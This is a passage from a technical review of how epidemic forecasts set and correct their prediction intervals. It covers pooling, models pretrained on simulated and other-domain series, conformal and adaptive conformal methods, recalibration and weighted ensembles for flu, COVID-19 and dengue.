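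Partial pooling avoids this problem by estimating how much the places differ. If the local estimate has variance v, the true rates vary between places with standard deviation τ, and the average rate is known, then the combined estimate has standard deviation

$$\left(\frac1v+\frac1{\tau^2}\right)^{-1/2}$$

With five weeks of local data, borrowing reduces this value from 0.063 to 0.027. With 20 weeks, borrowing barely helps, reducing it only from 0.0078 to 0.0075.

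Pooling can also make the noise estimate wrong for every place, much as calm years can distort the estimate from a long local history. Intervals are then too wide in quiet places and too narrow in noisy ones, even if average coverage looks almost right.

### Three measures of the same flu seasons

In *Flusion*, Ray, Wang and colleagues (2024) made up for the short record of US flu admissions by adding two older measures of flu. One was the rate of laboratory-confirmed flu hospitalisations at selected facilities, which they adjusted for changes in testing. The other was an estimate of the share of doctors' visits due to flu, which multiplies the share of visits for flu-like illness by the share of laboratory tests that are positive for flu. They left out the 2009 pandemic seasons and the two winters when COVID-19 suppressed flu.

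Flusion averages the quantiles from three models, all of which pooled data across places. Two use gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. These two were trained on all three measures of flu, while the third, a Bayesian autoregressive model, was trained only on hospital admissions.

Flusion was the top-performing model in FluSight's 2023/24 season. Ray and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered and found that most of its success came from a gradient boosting model trained jointly on several measures and many places. This is good evidence for pooling closely related series, since all the series here described the same disease in the same country.

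The FluSight result is weaker evidence about width because FluSight compares models mainly by the weighted interval score (WIS), which penalizes wrong outer intervals only mildly. The combined forecast also averages the three models' quantiles, so its interval is exactly as wide as their intervals are on average. Disagreement among the models about where admissions are heading does not widen it.

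### Forecasting COVID-19 without COVID-19 data

A new disease has no earlier data of its own to add to the training set. In *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting*, Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026) tested what a forecaster could have done with data available before January 2020. They trained transformers, a type of neural network, on data from other respiratory diseases, simulated epidemics or both, and forecast weekly COVID-19 cases in US states and Puerto Rico from June 2020 to December 2022.

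Each network takes the last 20 observations and directly outputs quantiles for one to four weeks ahead. A training example is 20 consecutive observations plus the next four, so a series of 100 observations provides 77 overlapping examples. The real series covered influenza, mumps, tuberculosis and other diseases. The simulated ones came from a model in which a virus evolves and people gain immunity, with settings drawn from wide ranges. Osthus and colleagues made 20 versions of each simulation by changing its speed, and added noise and outliers to some of them.

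| Training data | Time series | Training examples | Average times the network saw each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, other respiratory diseases | 2,167 | 2.1 million | 11.8 |
| Simulated, total cases | 36,600 | 8.6 million | 2.9 |
| Simulated, cases by variant | 36,570 | 9.8 million | 2.5 |
| All of these | 75,337 | 20.6 million | 1.2 |

They used each of the four networks both to forecast total cases directly and to forecast each variant of the virus separately and add up the results. This gave eight forecasters.

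All eight forecasters beat a baseline that predicts no change from the latest week. Their WIS relative to the baseline ranged from 0.77, for the network trained on real data and given total cases, to 0.63, for the network trained on all the data and given cases by variant. None had a relative WIS above 0.80 at any horizon. Training on simulations alone generally beat training on real data alone, and training on both was better still.

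As usual, coverage was close to nominal at one week and fell below it by four weeks. From July 2020 to December 2021, the 95% intervals covered 84% to 88% of observations, compared with 80% for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble. Four of the eight forecasters also had a better relative WIS than the ensemble.

The new networks had advantages in the comparison with the hub. Osthus and colleagues used case counts as revised by September 2023, while hub teams had to use provisional ones. The variant forecasts would have been impossible in real time because genetic data arrive late. The networks were not trained on COVID-19 data, but Osthus and colleagues designed the simulations after the pandemic and acknowledge that their knowledge of it may have influenced the design.

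Adding up variants may also have affected interval width, because the procedure draws each variant's count separately, and errors that all variants share, such as those from a change in testing, partly cancel in the sum. Huang's national totals had the same problem. Forecasting by variant still helped when waves were about to fall or already falling. At the Omicron peak in New Mexico, the forecasts by variant fell steeply, as cases did, while forecasts of total cases stayed flat or fell slightly.

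### More examples or better ones?

The combined training set was ten times as large as the real one, so its advantage could have come from quantity alone. To check, Osthus and colleagues retrained the networks on subsets of 2,500, 25,000, 250,000, 1 million, 2.5 million, 5 million and 10 million examples, as far as each source allowed. Scores generally improved up to about 1 million examples and then levelled off. At equal sizes, networks trained on simulated data still tended to score better than those trained on real data, and networks trained on the mixture tended to score best, so quantity can't explain all of the differences between sources.

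The kind of data seems to explain much of the rest. Osthus and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish real series of other diseases from simulated ones, then gave it 6,885 stretches of COVID-19 data. It classified more than 90% of them as more likely to be simulated. COVID-19 waves did not follow the seasons, and neither did many of the simulated waves. However, the classifier had only two options, so COVID-19 could have been unlike both and still have been classified as simulated.

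The retraining experiment also varied the number of examples much more than the number of outbreaks. If Osthus and colleagues drew the subsets at random, 250,000 real examples would include about 115 from each series on average, so nearly every outbreak would still be represented. The plateau at 1 million examples therefore does not show how many epidemics are enough for a forecaster.

For each training size, the article gives relative point error and WIS but not interval width or coverage. There is no strong reason to expect intervals to narrow steadily as training data increase, because a network trained with the quantile loss has no separate term for parameter uncertainty, the part that more data reliably shrinks. The network learns how widely outcomes varied after similar patterns in its training data. More examples of the same kind make that estimate more precise, but examples from noisier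 diseases can widen the interval.

The New Mexico forecasts suggest that the networks may have borrowed other diseases' noise along with their dynamics. Networks trained only on real data put the lower end of their 95% intervals noticeably low, which Osthus and colleagues suggest may be due to noise in the training series. The network trained on real data and given total cases also had the worst WIS of the eight, even though another forecaster had less accurate medians.

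### Borrowing the forecast but not its width

A forecaster can use simulations for the central forecast and measure its uncertainty with data from the disease itself. *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* (Murph, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) does this for weekly COVID-19 cases in US states. The original method of analogues finds past periods that resemble the present and bases its forecast on what followed them. Murph and colleagues replaced those past periods with a library of simulated epidemics, whose reproduction numbers ranged from about 1.1 to 19.2.

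The method works as follows:

1. It compares the last five weeks of cases with 18,387 simulated segments, using week-to-week changes.
2. It selects the 4,422 closest segments and takes the median of what followed them as the forecast.
3. It puts a negative binomial distribution around that forecast, with a separate dispersion parameter for each horizon, estimated from the method's own recent errors.

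Murph and colleagues considered using the spread of the selected segments as the interval, but rejected this because they had made the library as varied as possible, and that variety would widen the interval whatever the real epidemic was doing. With their approach, adding simulations narrows the interval only if it reduces the errors on real data.

The drawback is that the width initially depends on very few errors. After 11 weeks of data, the method has errors from six one-week forecasts but only three four-week forecasts. Early estimates of the dispersion parameter were often close to zero, which implies enormous scatter. Murph and colleagues therefore required the parameter to be above 1, which still allows very wide intervals.

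Coverage nearly matched the nominal level across all states and horizons after August 2020. It was slightly too high for intervals from 10% to 70% and slightly too low from 80% upwards. The method was better calibrated than most forecasts of US cases. However, the published comparison combines all four horizons, so intervals that were too wide at one week could have offset intervals that were too narrow at four. Using the data available at the time of each forecast, the method also had a better WIS than about 76% of the hub's models.

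The coverage check also leaves out the earliest forecasts, which had some of the widest intervals. In late July 2020, the upper end of the four-week-ahead interval for California was above 350,000 weekly cases. Murph and colleagues defend this by noting that California later reported 852,280 cases in one week, but that was during the Omicron wave, well over a year later, and does not show that 350,000 was a sensible upper limit for August 2020.

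### Pretrained models with the right width

Pretrained time-series models, often called foundation models, learn from data well outside epidemiology, including energy, transport and weather. They can forecast a new series without refitting.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured the calibration of five pretrained models on six datasets, none of them about epidemics. It compared these models with ARIMA and with N-BEATS, a neural network trained separately on each dataset. Calibration error was the average gap between each of nine quantile levels, from 0.1 to 0.9, and the share of observations below the predicted quantile. The paper also divided the width of each interval by the spread of the actual data, so a forecast that always matched the data's overall distribution would have a width of 1.

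The table gives the calibration error first, then the width. The last row is a test on pure noise, where the correct width is 1.

| Data | Pretrained models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily shop sales | 0.03–0.05, 0.23–0.26 | 0.11, 0.54 | 0.13, 0.64 |
| Daily crime reports | 0.01–0.04, 0.25–0.29 | 0.10, 0.55 | 0.17, 0.85 |
| Monthly patent filings | 0.15–0.26, 0.09–0.11 | 0.24, 0.05 | 0.25, 0.09 |
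| Random noise | 0.00–0.01, 0.98–1.05 | 0.07, 1.12 | 0.12, 2.03 |

On shop sales and crime, the pretrained models had intervals about half as wide as those of N-BEATS and were better calibrated. Their median forecasts were about as accurate, so the narrower intervals came mainly from better estimates of uncertainty. The comparison with ARIMA is less informative because the ARIMA model was probably set up incorrectly. Its intervals were twice the correct width on random noise, which a properly fitted ARIMA model should handle almost perfectly.

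Every model did badly on patent filings, which are the most like a short surveillance record because they are monthly counts with only 128 past values as input. For four of the five pretrained models, coverage fell short by less than 10 percentage points on average, but the quantiles were off by 15 to 21 points. This suggests that the problem was more that the intervals were centred too high or too low than that they were too narrow.

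Adler and colleagues also found that models that feed their own forecasts back in as input were overconfident when forecasting 256 steps ahead, and more so when they forecast only 16 or 32 steps at a time. A four-week epidemic forecast fits in a single pass, so it need not have this problem. A more serious limitation for epidemic forecasting is that the study did not test quantiles beyond 0.1 and 0.9, so it does not show whether 95% intervals are wide enough.

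### Pretrained models on flu and other respiratory infections

*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) compares a pretrained model of the same name with the ensemble from RespiCast, Europe's respiratory forecasting hub. The comparison covers flu-like illness and acute respiratory infections in 31 countries, with 67 forecast dates between October 2024 and January 2026. The model used the data available on each date. None of the real datasets listed for its pretraining is dedicated to epidemics.

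Chronos-2 scored about as well as the ensemble on WIS at one week and better at longer horizons, especially for acute respiratory infections. Forecasting all countries jointly improved its WIS further. Ansari and colleagues report that the advantage at longer horizons was highly statistically significant, but the forecast dates span little more than one winter and neighbouring countries share epidemics, so the forecasts are less independent than the test assumes. Relative WIS also doesn't separate the gain from better medians from the gain from better widths.

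On general forecasting benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues checked 90%, 95% and 98% intervals, and Chronos-2 was the best calibrated of the models they compared in nearly every case. When they retrained it on different data, simulated series alone gave better scores than real series alone, and a mixture of the two scored best, as with Osthus and colleagues. However, the real data contained no groups of related series, which put the version trained only on real data at a disadvantage on tasks that involve such groups.

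Some recent influenza comparisons don't test intervals. Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, forecast flu-like illness in ten US regions with a wide range of models. They say their best model's forecasts "stay calibrated" at longer horizons, but they scored only point forecasts, which can't show calibration.

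Their results do show how much pretraining might justify narrowing an interval. The table gives the mean squared error of two transformers, PatchTST and iTransformer, which they pretrained on different data and then trained on flu-like illness data.

| Pretraining data | PatchTST, 1 week | PatchTST, 4 weeks | iTransformer, 1 week | iTransformer, 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.129 | 0.722 | 0.162 | 0.784 |
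| Flu hospitalisations | 0.124 | 0.678 | 0.138 | 0.702 |
| COVID-19 deaths | 0.133 | 0.686 | 0.153 | 0.827 |
| Road traffic | 0.131 | 0.684 | 0.147 | 0.784 |
| Mixed series from many fields | 0.130 | 0.677 | 0.143 | 0.736 |

If the error distribution keeps the same shape, the correct interval width is proportional to the square root of these figures. Without pretraining, PatchTST's intervals should be 2.4 times as wide at four weeks as at one. The best pretraining would narrow the correct four-week intervals by only 3%.

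Jafari and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps most when the borrowed data are closely related to flu. That holds for iTransformer, but for PatchTST at four weeks, pretraining on road traffic data helped almost as much as pretraining on flu hospitalisations. Data from another epidemic can also make forecasts worse, as iTransformer's four-week forecasts were worse after pretraining on COVID-19 deaths than without pretraining.

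### Pretraining volume and the history supplied

The width of a pretrained model's prediction interval can depend on how many series its developers trained it on and how much local history the user supplies. These studies provide little evidence about either effect. Adler and colleagues supplied 512 past values for most datasets and 128 for two, and did not vary the amount within a dataset. Jafari and colleagues compared 3 and 20 years of flu data, but again measured point errors rather than interval width.

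Ansari and colleagues advise that more history generally improves accuracy as long as it is informative, and that performance deteriorates with fewer than about ten observations. They also extended the maximum training input from 2,048 to 8,192 values, which improved scores slightly, mainly for data recorded every few minutes. For weekly counts, 2,048 values already cover 39 years.

None of these studies measures how interval width changes with the length of history supplied, though pretrained models make this easy to test. A researcher could give a model one, three or ten years of local data for the same forecast date and record interval width and coverage at each horizon. They could then check whether conformal intervals, covered in the next section, better correct any remaining error.

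The effect on interval width is hard to predict because Chronos-2 rescales each series by the mean and standard deviation of the history it receives. Suppose weekly cases have recently had a standard deviation of 200, but a longer history includes a large earlier wave that raises it to 2,000. A change of 200 cases is then a tenth as large in the network's input. The network's output is also multiplied by 2,000 instead of 200, so the final interval keeps the same width only if the network has learned to produce an interval a tenth as wide before that multiplication.

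## How can intervals be corrected after training, horizon by horizon?

Forecasters can widen intervals that are too narrow without refitting the model, by measuring how far past forecasts missed. They correct each horizon separately because four-week errors are usually larger than one-week errors. These corrections assume that future errors will resemble past ones, which is often false when a wave begins.

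### Split conformal prediction

The simplest correction is split conformal prediction, which Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) describe in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*. For counts at a horizon of h weeks, it works as follows:

1. Fit the forecaster to the earlier part of the history and hold out the rest.
2. Forecast h weeks ahead from each held-out date and record the size of each error, here on the log(count + 1) scale.
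3. Sort the n errors and take the k-th smallest, where 1 − α is the nominal level and

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

4. Extend the interval by that distance on both sides of each new h-week forecast.

Suppose there are 39 held-out errors at each horizon. For a 95% interval, k is 40 × 0.95 = 38, so the second-largest error sets the width. Let that error be 0.30 at one week and 0.62 at four weeks, and let the forecast be 120 admissions at both. The log of 120 + 1 is 4.796, so the four-week interval runs from 4.176 to 5.416 on the log scale. Taking exponentials and subtracting 1 gives 64.1 to 223.9 admissions. The same calculation gives 88.6 to 162.3 admissions at one week.

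The four-week interval contains the whole counts from 65 to 223. Rounding its ends outwards, to 64 and 224, adds two counts and hardly changes coverage, but rounding matters more for small counts. With a forecast of 2 admissions, the same error gives an interval of 0.6 to 4.6, which contains the counts 1 to 4. Rounding outwards gives 0 to 5, which raises coverage from 81% to 98% if admissions follow a Poisson distribution with mean 2.

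This version extends equally far up and down on the log scale, which makes it wider than necessary if most misses are on one side. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (Wang and Hyndman, 2024) sets the two ends separately. Each end of a 95% interval then leaves out 2.5% of outcomes, so under the split conformal rule a finite interval needs 39 errors instead of 19.

### How many held-out errors are enough?

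The method's guarantee assumes that the held-out errors and the new error are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The probability that the new error is no larger than the k-th smallest held-out error is then at least k/(n + 1), so coverage is at least the nominal level on average.

That average is over all the held-out samples the forecaster might have had. With only one sample, actual coverage depends partly on luck. For independent errors, Pasche and colleagues give its distribution, a beta distribution, whose standard deviation is

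$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n+2}},\qquad p=\frac{k}{n+1}$$

For a 95% interval, this gives:

| Held-out errors | Error that sets the width | SD of actual coverage | Chance that coverage is below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Largest | 4.8 points | 14% |
| 39 | Second largest | 3.4 points | 9% |
| 99 | Fifth largest | 2.2 points | 3% |
| 199 | Tenth largest | 1.5 points | 0.4% |

With fewer than 19 errors, k exceeds n and the interval is infinite. The 98% interval that forecast hubs request needs at least 49 errors to be finite. Pasche and colleagues avoid infinite intervals by fitting a standard extreme-value distribution to the largest errors and extrapolating from it, a method they tested on river floods. The width then depends on an assumption about how the largest errors behave, which is hard to check with a short epidemic record.

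A team has fewer past errors to work from at long horizons. After 30 weekly forecasts, it knows the outcomes of 29 one-week forecasts, 26 four-week forecasts and 22 eight-week forecasts. The longer forecasts also cover overlapping periods. Those 29 weeks contain only seven separate four-week periods and three separate eight-week periods, so the table is too optimistic at long horizons.

Pooling states adds few independent errors. Holding out a longer stretch of history adds more, but leaves less data for training.

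### When the held-out errors come from a quieter period

Forecast errors in an epidemic are not exchangeable because their size depends on the epidemic's phase. If the held-out errors come from a quiet summer and errors double when a wave begins, a nominal 95% interval covers only about 67% of outcomes. More held-out errors from the same summer would make the estimated width more precise, but the interval would still be too narrow for the wave.

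Dengue forecasts for Mexico and Malaysia show a milder version of this problem. *TREA-Net* (Shukla, Panja and colleagues, 2026) started with forecasts from TiRex, a pretrained time-series model, and corrected them using an epidemic model driven by temperature and rainfall. It learned the correction from long records in Colombia and Nicaragua, then adapted it with 104 weeks of local data. Its 90% intervals came from a conformal method that replaces old forecast errors with new ones as outcomes arrive.

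The intervals covered about 87% of observations in Mexico and 81% in Malaysia. Shukla and colleagues note that incidence was mostly low in the validation period, while the test period had larger epidemic peaks. Updating the errors did not fully make up for this change.

In Mexico, the corrected forecasts had eight-week intervals 29.6% narrower than those of TiRex alone, with about the same coverage. This is probably because the forecasts themselves improved, since their average error over all eight weeks fell by 15%, from 60 to 51 cases. At one and two weeks, TiRex alone had the narrower intervals. In Malaysia, where the correction changed the forecasts less, the widths were about equal. The paper gives only one coverage figure per country, so Mexico's narrower eight-week intervals may have covered less than 87%.

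### Adjusting the level after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference changes the nominal level as outcomes arrive. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a working value, αₜ, and update it after every observation:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here errₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it did not, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises αₜ slightly, which narrows it. For a 95% interval, it takes 19 hits to offset one miss.

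Whatever the data, the share of misses approaches α in the long run. After T observations it differs from α by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

With α₁ = 0.05 and Gibbs and Candès's step size of 0.005, the bound is 191/T. Weekly forecasts would need 3,820 weeks, or 73 years, to lower it to five percentage points. This is the worst case, and the method can do much better in practice. But Gibbs and Candès tested it on daily share prices, using 1,250 past trading days to set each interval, and few epidemic forecasters have that much data.

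The method also responds slowly at the start of a wave. With a step size of 0.005, four misses in a row lower αₜ from 0.05 to 0.031. If the held-out errors are normally distributed, this widens the interval by only 10%, although the errors may have doubled.

A larger step size causes the opposite problem. If γ is 0.05, a single miss lowers αₜ to 0.0025. A finite interval at that level needs 399 held-out errors, which is nearly eight years of weekly forecasts. With 39 held-out errors, the next nine intervals would be infinite.

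At longer horizons, the adjustment also starts later. When the outcome of a four-week forecast arrives, the team has already issued three more forecasts. The intervals may then stay wide after the peak, when errors have shrunk again. Intervals that are too wide after the peak can offset those that were too narrow before it, making long-run coverage correct.

### Separate corrections for each horizon

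Several newer methods adapt the update to forecasts many steps ahead. *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2024) allows a different target and step size at each horizon. *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2026) also estimates the average recent error at each horizon, to correct forecasts that are consistently too high or too low. It assumes that this bias changes slowly, but in epidemics the bias often reverses at the peak, so a correction learned during growth could make the first forecasts of the decline worse.

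Setting each horizon's width separately can also produce intervals that narrow at longer horizons, when they should widen. In Wang and Hyndman's simulated data, a method that directly adjusts the width after each hit or miss made the three-step interval wider than the two-step interval in only 38% of cases. Their preferred method raised the share to 53% by also predicting each error from past errors at the same horizon and predicted errors at shorter horizons.

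On Australian electricity demand, this method's intervals were 19% narrower than the first method's at three days and 22% narrower at seven, with roughly similar coverage. Wang and Hyndman prove that long-run coverage at each horizon will be at least the nominal level, but warn that it can be too low for a limited period.

These methods aim for correct coverage at each horizon, not over the whole path. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) instead combines the errors at all horizons into a single score. It first divides each error by the typical size of recent errors at that horizon, so that the largest errors, usually those at long horizons, don't dominate the score.

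### A neural network that sets the width

In *Neural Conformal Control for Time Series Forecasting*, Li and Rodríguez (2025) trained a network to predict the size of the next errors from past errors, interval widths and misses, so that intervals can be adjusted before they miss. A final step widens the intervals if they have missed too often recently and narrows them if they have missed too rarely.

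They compared it with other conformal methods on flu-like illness and COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States, using the same central forecasts. Each cell below gives the gap between coverage and nominal level in percentage points, averaged over many levels, followed by the WIS. Lower is better for both.

| Data and horizon | Neural Conformal Control | Adaptive conformal inference | Standard conformal method |
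|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, 1 week | 5.5, 0.113 | 7.6, 0.118 | 8.0, 0.117 |
| COVID-19, 4 weeks | 9.7, 0.213 | 11.3, 0.221 | 13.0, 0.217 |
| Flu, 1 week | 10.4, 0.134 | 10.9, 0.116 | 12.5, 0.115 |
| Flu, 4 weeks | 10.5, 0.150 | 13.8, 0.186 | 16.0, 0.182 |

The network had the smallest gap in every row, and for flu its advantage grew with the horizon. But an average gap of about 10 points at four weeks is still large. The gap also doesn't show whether the 95% intervals in particular were wide enough.

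Better coverage sometimes came with a worse WIS or wider intervals. When Li and Rodríguez removed the part of the training objective that rewards correct coverage, the one-week coverage gap for flu rose from 10.4 to 15.4 points, but the WIS improved slightly. They acknowledge that their intervals were wider than those of other methods on a few datasets, though they give no table of widths.

The network can also use data from other regions, which helps when there are few local errors to learn from. In one test, Li and Rodríguez trained it on only the ten weeks before the 2021–22 respiratory season. Its average gap fell below 10 points early in the season, while the other methods still had large gaps by week ten.

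Adaptive methods can also cause crossing among the many intervals that hubs require. If an outcome falls outside the 90% interval but inside the 95% one, the update widens the first and narrows the second, which can leave the 90% interval extending beyond the 95% one. One method in the comparison produced no valid set of flu intervals until Li and Rodríguez sorted them, and sorting can worsen coverage. Their network's design and an extra adjustment at forecast time largely prevent crossing.

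### Recalibrating the whole forecast distribution

Recalibration corrects all the quantiles together, using the PIT values of past forecasts. Suppose only 90% of past observations fell below a forecaster's 0.975 quantile. The correction relabels that value as the 0.90 quantile and looks further out for a new 0.975 quantile. If F is the original cumulative distribution and G(p) is the share of past PIT values at or below p, the corrected distribution is

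$$F^*(y)=G(F(y))$$

This correction can widen, narrow or shift a forecast, but it can't assign probability to counts that had zero probability in the original forecast.

*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld, 2021) combines three versions of G. One follows the past PIT values closely but needs plenty of data. Another fits a smooth beta distribution to them, which works with less data but can perform poorly in the tails. The third leaves the forecast unchanged, which guards against overcorrection.

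They tested the method on 27 flu forecasters over nine seasons, from 2010–11 to 2018–19. The forecasts covered the share of doctors' visits for flu-like illness in ten US regions and the whole country. For one to four weeks ahead, recalibration improved the average log score of almost all the forecasters. It also made the PIT values nearly uniform for all but two very poor forecasters. Recalibrating the combined forecast of all 27 improved its score about as much as forecasting two days later would have.

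The method worked less well for the timing and height of the season's peak, where it improved the forecasts of only about three quarters of the forecasters. Late in the season, these forecasts are nearly certain and correct, so a correction learned from them makes earlier forecasts too confident.

Rumack and colleagues also had to account for the phase of the epidemic, because forecasts often have opposite biases before and after the peak, and a single correction for the whole season would mix them. They corrected each week's forecasts using only forecasts made in other seasons within three weeks of the same date. In mid-season, this gives 616 PIT values per horizon (8 seasons × 7 weeks × 11 places), but they come from only eight seasons.

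This approach suits a disease that peaks at about the same time each year. It would help much less with COVID-19 waves or an early flu season such as 2022–23. The test also somewhat favored the approach, because it used later seasons to correct earlier ones, which a forecaster could not do in real time.

### Giving better forecasters more weight

A hub can also correct its combined forecast by changing how much each team contributes. An untrained ensemble gives every team equal weight, while a trained one favours teams with good recent scores. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, used the weights

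$$w_m=\frac{e^{-\theta r_m}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta r_j}}$$

where rₘ is team m's recent WIS divided by that of a baseline. If θ is 0, all weights are equal. If θ is 5, a team with a relative WIS of 0.8 gets 7.4 times the weight of a team with 1.2. The ensemble then takes the weighted median or mean of the teams' forecasts at each quantile.

This indirect correction has a limited effect on interval width. Ray and colleagues found that the ensemble's 95% intervals were usually about as wide as those of a typical team. Reweighting the teams does not correct overconfidence if nearly all of them are overconfident.

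*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared trained ensembles for US influenza admissions with the untrained median that CDC used. The trained ensembles used weights based on the previous two, four or six weeks. The table shows the trained medians' WIS relative to the untrained one, where values below 1 are better, and the coverage of their 95% intervals.

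| Season and level | Untrained coverage | 2-week training | 4-week training | 6-week training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23, states | 81% | 0.87, 87% | 0.90, 87% | 0.92, 88% |
| 2023–24, states | 92% | 0.97, 94% | 1.03, 94% | 0.97, 95% |
| 2024–25, states | 91% | 0.96, 94% | 1.01, 93% | 1.01, 94% |
| 2022–23, national | 81% | 1.10, 79% | 0.97, 79% | 0.97, 73% |
| 2023–24, national | 91% | 1.02, 90% | 1.11, 91% | 0.91, 93% |
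| 2024–25, national | 92% | 0.91, 93% | 0.95, 93% | 1.08, 92% |

The most consistent benefit in the study was at state level, where training brought coverage closer to 95% in all three seasons and with all three windows. National coverage is too imprecise to compare, since the difference between 81% and 79% in 2022–23 probably comes from a single forecast out of about 52. The results also combine all horizons, so they do not show whether training helped more one week ahead or four.

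More training data did not reliably improve the score. The six-week window improved it at both levels in the first two seasons, but worsened it in 2024–25, when admissions changed rapidly and had several peaks. Frutos and colleagues suggest that shorter windows may suit such seasons, but a hub cannot know in advance what kind of season is coming. They conclude that the untrained median may still be the better choice until one trained version does well consistently.

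Weighted means were riskier than weighted medians. For national forecasts in 2022–23, the trained means had a WIS 2.3 to 3.6 times that of the untrained median. Ray and colleagues had earlier found that a few extreme forecasts could badly distort an equally weighted mean.

A comparison of trained and untrained ensembles for COVID-19 shows when training is likely to help. From May 2021 to March 2022, trained ensembles had a better average WIS than untrained ones for US deaths but a worse one for US cases. Some teams forecast deaths well for months, partly because reported cases give early warning of deaths, but no team forecast cases consistently well. In Europe, the trained ensembles did worse than the untrained ones for both cases and deaths.

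Training an ensemble on recent scores can fail, as it did during the Delta wave. In July 2021, only one team predicted rapid growth in cases, and it earned by far the best score. The trained ensemble gave that team more weight just before the wave peaked, and the team then predicted continued growth. Much the same happened with another team during the Omicron wave. Capping each team's weight at 20% or 30% greatly improved the case forecasts, but lower caps also slightly reduced the coverage of the 95% intervals.

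### Coverage on average and coverage during a surge

A correction can give intervals the right average coverage and still fail when hospitals most need it. Suppose 95% intervals cover 99% of outcomes in 42 quiet weeks and 78% in ten weeks of rapid growth. Average coverage over the year is 95%, but during the surge the intervals miss 22% of outcomes instead of the intended 5%. Ray and colleagues give the same warning about average coverage.

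No method can guarantee correct coverage in every situation without assumptions about the data. Wang and Hyndman note that such a guarantee can require intervals of infinite average length, even with independent observations.

Forecasters can still improve coverage during surges by starting with a model whose intervals widen when growth is fast. Pasche and colleagues describe a conformal method that moves both ends of the model's interval by the same amount, so intervals that were wider before the correction stay wider after it. How well this works in a surge depends on whether the original model's intervals widen when cases become harder to predict.

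Another option is to keep separate held-out errors for periods when recent counts are rising. This needs much more data, because each horizon then requires at least 19 errors from growth periods alone. If a flu season has about ten weeks of growth, collecting them takes at least two seasons, and the interval width then reflects only two surges. Trained ensembles have a similar problem. Frutos and colleagues could not carry weights over from one season to the next because the participating models changed, and in 2022–23 the flu wave came too early for them to compare all the trained ensembles before the peak.
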